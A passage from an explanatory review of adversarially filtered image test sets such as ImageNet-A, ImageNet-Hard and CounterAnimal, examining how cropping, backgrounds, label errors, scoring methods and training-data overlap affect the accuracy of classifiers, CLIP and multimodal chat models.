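They then tried to direct the networks to the right part of the picture with an object detector, which proposes regions and then classifies each one. With a ResNeXt-101 as its classifier, the detector classified 22.3% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 5.9% for the network alone, or 7.4% with larger input images.

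Ten volunteers also cropped the objects by hand. They discarded 127 photos that showed several classes or an object they couldn't recognize even with the label, including one labeled "ambulance" that didn't show an ambulance. This left 7,373 photos.

Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger when the picture is resized for the network. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object at roughly its original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 25.2% for enlarged crops and zero for whole photos, so removing the background accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. But ResNet-50 is an awkward choice for this experiment because the filter had removed the photos that ResNet-50 could recognize, so almost any change to the remaining ones was likely to raise its score.

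The other networks are better evidence. The middle columns of this table show the effect of hand cropping, and the last two show the same networks on ImageNet-A-Plus, a smaller set that Li and colleagues made from the crops:

| Network | ImageNet-A, whole photos | ImageNet-A, cropped | Photos chosen for ImageNet-A-Plus, before editing | ImageNet-A-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
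| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.2% | 38.0% | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 28.6% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 35.5% | 49.6% |

Background was clearly a large part of the problem, but the best network still failed on 40% of the cropped photos.

### ImageNet-A-Plus and its human test

Li and colleagues wanted to test how well a network recognizes the object itself. They removed all photos in which the object took up less than an eighth of its usual share of the picture, and all photos whose crop ResNet-50 recognized. They then trimmed the remaining 3,286 photos so that each object filled about as much of the picture as in ImageNet, for example 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox.

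Removing the photos that ResNet-50 recognized was another round of adversarial filtering. It discarded the photos that cropping had helped that network recognize, which is why ResNet-50 scores zero. The filtering probably also makes the gains in the last two columns understate the effect of background, because similar networks tend to recognize similar crops.

For the human comparison, four adults aged 20 to 24 studied three example photos of each class. To continue, they had to classify at least 90% of 200 ordinary ImageNet photos correctly. The two who passed got 79.5% and 76.7% of 600 ImageNet-A-Plus photos right, about 30 percentage points more than the best network. Only 47 photos were misclassified by both.

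Two people who had passed an entry test can't represent people in general, and the test also measured how well they had learned 200 class names. But the best network had been trained on far more examples than they had seen, so the gap was real in 2021. EVA-02-L scored 87.7% on the original ImageNet-A, but this doesn't show that the gap has closed, because ImageNet-A-Plus uses different photos. Nobody seems to have tested the newer models on ImageNet-A-Plus.

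### How much a better crop recovers

Taesiri and colleagues let software try many crops of each photo. They resized the photo to 36 different scales and took nine crops at each, from a grid of three by three positions, which made 324 versions. A network passed if it classified at least one version correctly. They also picked the 36 most useful of these crops and repeated the test with those. The results on ImageNet-A were:

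| Network | Standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 31.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 55.7% | 66.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6% | 68.4% | 78.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Guessing among 200 classes | 0.5% | 18% | 100% |

These are upper limits, because choosing the best crop requires knowing the right answer. The last column is especially hard to interpret. The 100% for guessing assumes that the guesser never repeats a class. With independent guesses, the chance of at least one being correct is 1 − (199/200)³²⁴, or 80%, which is still higher than ResNet-50's score. The network gives similar answers for neighbouring crops, so it makes far fewer than 324 independent guesses.

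Enlarging ImageNet-A's photos and keeping only their centres, which can be done without knowing the answer, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.6%. ViT-B/32 reached 24.7% in the same way. The objects tend to be near the middle, so a network could improve on this test just by giving more weight to the centre. Cropping did not improve CLIP's accuracy, perhaps because CLIP uses some of the surroundings to recognize an object.

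Software that has to find the right crop itself recovers much less accuracy. A method called MEMO adjusts a network to each test photo until it gives consistent answers to 16 altered copies. Taesiri and colleagues modified MEMO to use random zooms as the copies. Accuracy rose from 0% to 1.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 8.0% to 13.6% for a version with stronger training.

They also ask whether ten years of progress in classification was mainly about learning where to look. AlexNet, from 2012, gets 90% of ordinary ImageNet photos right when it is given the best of 324 crops of each. But by their count, random guessing would get 32% with that many tries. On ImageNet-A, AlexNet remains far behind CLIP even with the best crop, so newer networks evidently also recognize odd-looking objects better.

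### A test set chosen against CLIP

ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 crops. Taesiri and colleagues collected them from ImageNet and five of its successors, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and from copies of ImageNet photos with artificial fog, snow, frost, blur and similar damage. They collected 13,925 images and kept 10,980 after reviewing the labels with 41 students and removing overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

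The three networks with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet change places:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |

ResNet-50 scores very poorly on ImageNet-A, whose photos were chosen because it misclassified them, but it easily beats CLIP on ImageNet-Hard, which was built the same way from CLIP's errors. ImageNet-Hard is difficult for a wider range of models, though. Older networks also struggle with it, whereas CLIP does fairly well on ImageNet-A. The best score on ImageNet-Hard was 39.0%, from EfficientNet-L2 with 800-pixel images, and none of 68 other models of CLIP's type reached 16%.

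Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong, and Guo's later check found more in the part taken from ImageNet. A perfect model would therefore score well below 100%.

Newer models also have faults that an ImageNet classifier can't have. *From What to How* (2025) describes more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models and sorts them by cause into four types: words with two meanings, such as "crane"; compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"; writing in the picture; and misleading visual associations. On the last type, CLIP did better than simple classifiers trained on image features. Filtering photos with ResNet-50 would not have revealed the confusion over "crane", because that network doesn't take class names as input.

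Test images with misleading writing are easy to make. The 2026 audit used 1,000 photos of objects with a misleading word attached, and the adversarially trained CLIP models classified 31.6% of them correctly. The audit also used a genetic algorithm to evolve text prompts that made an image generator draw animals a classifier would misname. One prompt asked for two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. CLIP had ten animals to choose from and classified 38.3% of the generated pictures correctly. But the algorithm used CLIP's own similarity scores to check whether a picture still showed the right animal, which is a weak substitute for human raters.

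### CounterAnimal and the cues that CLIP learned

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers had tested CLIP's robustness mostly on photos chosen to fool networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from captioned web images, so it may rely on different misleading cues. They built the CounterAnimal test set to find those cues.

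They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 iNaturalist photos of each animal, removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand, and labelled the background of each photo as snow, grass, water or one of 11 other types. Then they ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 on the photos. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than five points between backgrounds, they put the photos with the background where it was most accurate in an easy group and those with the background where it was least accurate in a hard group. The set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

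Five points is a low bar. With around 130 to 160 photos per group, the difference between two groups has a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone. Choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds adds to the exaggeration, as it did with ObjectNet's rooms. However, chance in one model's answers can't explain why other models also do worse on the hard group:

| Model | Trained on | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
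|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to form the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
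| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to these cues. But the difference is small among models with similar scores on the easy group. In the table, CLIP ranges from about level with the ImageNet network to five points behind it. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, CLIP was more than 60 points ahead of a network with the same ordinary accuracy. That lead evidently depended on which model's errors the photos represented.

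Larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy, which agrees with the early finding that size helps. More training data did not reliably reduce the drop, but carefully filtered data did.

The background's role in causing CounterAnimal's drop is less certain. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid parts of each photo from a CLIP ViT-B/16 to see which parts its answer depended on. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the reported rates of errors based on the background were 6.23% for the easy group and 7.26% for the hard one. If these are percentages of the errors, the background explains about 1.4 of the 14.5 extra percentage points of error on the hard photos. If they are percentages of all photos, it explains only about 1.0. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

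An animal's pose also tends to vary with its background. CounterAnimal's easy flamingos are in water and its hard ones are in the sky, where a flying flamingo has a different shape from a standing one. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks to separate the animals from their surroundings. For two of the CLIP models, the accuracy gaps between easy and hard photos, around 10% and 6%, hardly changed.

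Still, the masking test may miss some influence of the background. A model can rely on the bear and still predict "brown bear" rather than "polar bear" because of the grass. Agarwal and colleagues also changed the background directly, using an image generator to put objects from 33 classes in front of 20 backgrounds each. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Some of the drop may be due to unnatural edits, but it suggests that CLIP does depend on backgrounds and that CounterAnimal measures this poorly.

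### Chat models as classifiers

Multimodal chat models, which accept pictures and answer in words, are harder to score than classifiers because they can reply with anything. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compares several scoring methods on 31,250 ordinary ImageNet validation photos. GPT-4o got 75.4% when it had to name one of 1,000 listed classes exactly, 76.4% when software replaced unlisted answers with the nearest class name, and 70.9% when it answered freely without a list. LLaVA-OneVision got 43.4%, 52.7% and 62.0% under the same three methods. The choice of method can change both a model's score and its rank.

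Multiple-choice questions make the models look better. How hard these questions are depends on the wrong options. Replacing randomly chosen wrong options with easily confused classes lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%.

Corrected labels also helped the chat models more than the classifiers:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% |
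| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% |

Part of the rise is automatic, because the new scoring accepts any answer for the 4.3% of photos that fit none of the classes. EVA-02 still gained nothing. It had trained on ImageNet's labels and seems to have learned their mistakes. On photos with only one correct label, where that label differs from the original, EVA-02 was right 26.8% of the time and GPT-4o 38.3%. An adversarial set with many wrong labels would therefore be especially unfair to chat models.

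The study claims to be the first to give chat models the full list of 1,000 classes, but *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) had already done so with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The 2025 paper took one answer per image and ran Gemini at a setting that makes its answers vary between runs.

None of these scores comes from a natural adversarial set. For CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues tested two early chat models with 20 candidate classes per photo. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are smaller in percentage points than those of many CLIP models, but LLaVA-1.5 lost a quarter of its correct answers, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost less than a fifth. The published comparison isn't fair, because the CLIP scores in the table are identical to those from the 1,000-class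 test. All of these chat models are several generations old. The 2026 comparison left out GPT-5, which was already available, because of technical problems with access.

### Have models already seen the test photos?

ImageNet-A's photos came from public websites, as do the large collections used to train newer models. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that models trained on extra web data might score high partly because of this overlap.

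The best direct test of whether CLIP's success comes from overlap between its training data and the test sets is *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). The study started with 200 million captioned images and removed those that were more similar to the test photos than ImageNet's own training photos are. CLIP models were then trained on the remaining images. Across six test sets, their largest relative losses in accuracy were 11.1% on a set of sketches and 6.0% on a set of artistic renditions. Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that CLIP's training data contain the older test sets, but its results suggest that overlap explains only a small part of CLIP's success. A relative loss of 10% would lower a score of 71% to 64%, which is still far above the scores of the early networks.

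This doesn't answer the question for later models, which train on billions of images that outsiders often can't inspect. Memorization is also hard to detect from a model's answers. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained image-text models on popular tests and found that existing detection methods failed or gave inconsistent results. Their method changes the content of a test item in a controlled way, because a model that memorized the original tends to fail on the new version.

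Researchers also openly train on public test sets. *SwordBench* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's easy group for training and validation and its hard group for testing. This is legitimate for the paper's purpose, but once a model has been trained this way, its score on the easy group and the drop between the two groups are no longer meaningful.

### Results that still rest on old models

The newer studies mostly report accuracy, so it is unclear whether models' confidence scores have become better at indicating when their answers are wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues found large calibration errors on ImageNet-A, and a model with 88% accuracy could still assign high confidence to its wrong answers on the other 12%. For finding unknown unknowns, how well confidence indicates errors matters more than the rise in accuracy.

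Nobody seems to have rerun CATS4ML with newer models either. A new test would take little effort, but newer models may have been trained on the photos, which were on Flickr by 2015, and on the verdicts, which have been public for years.
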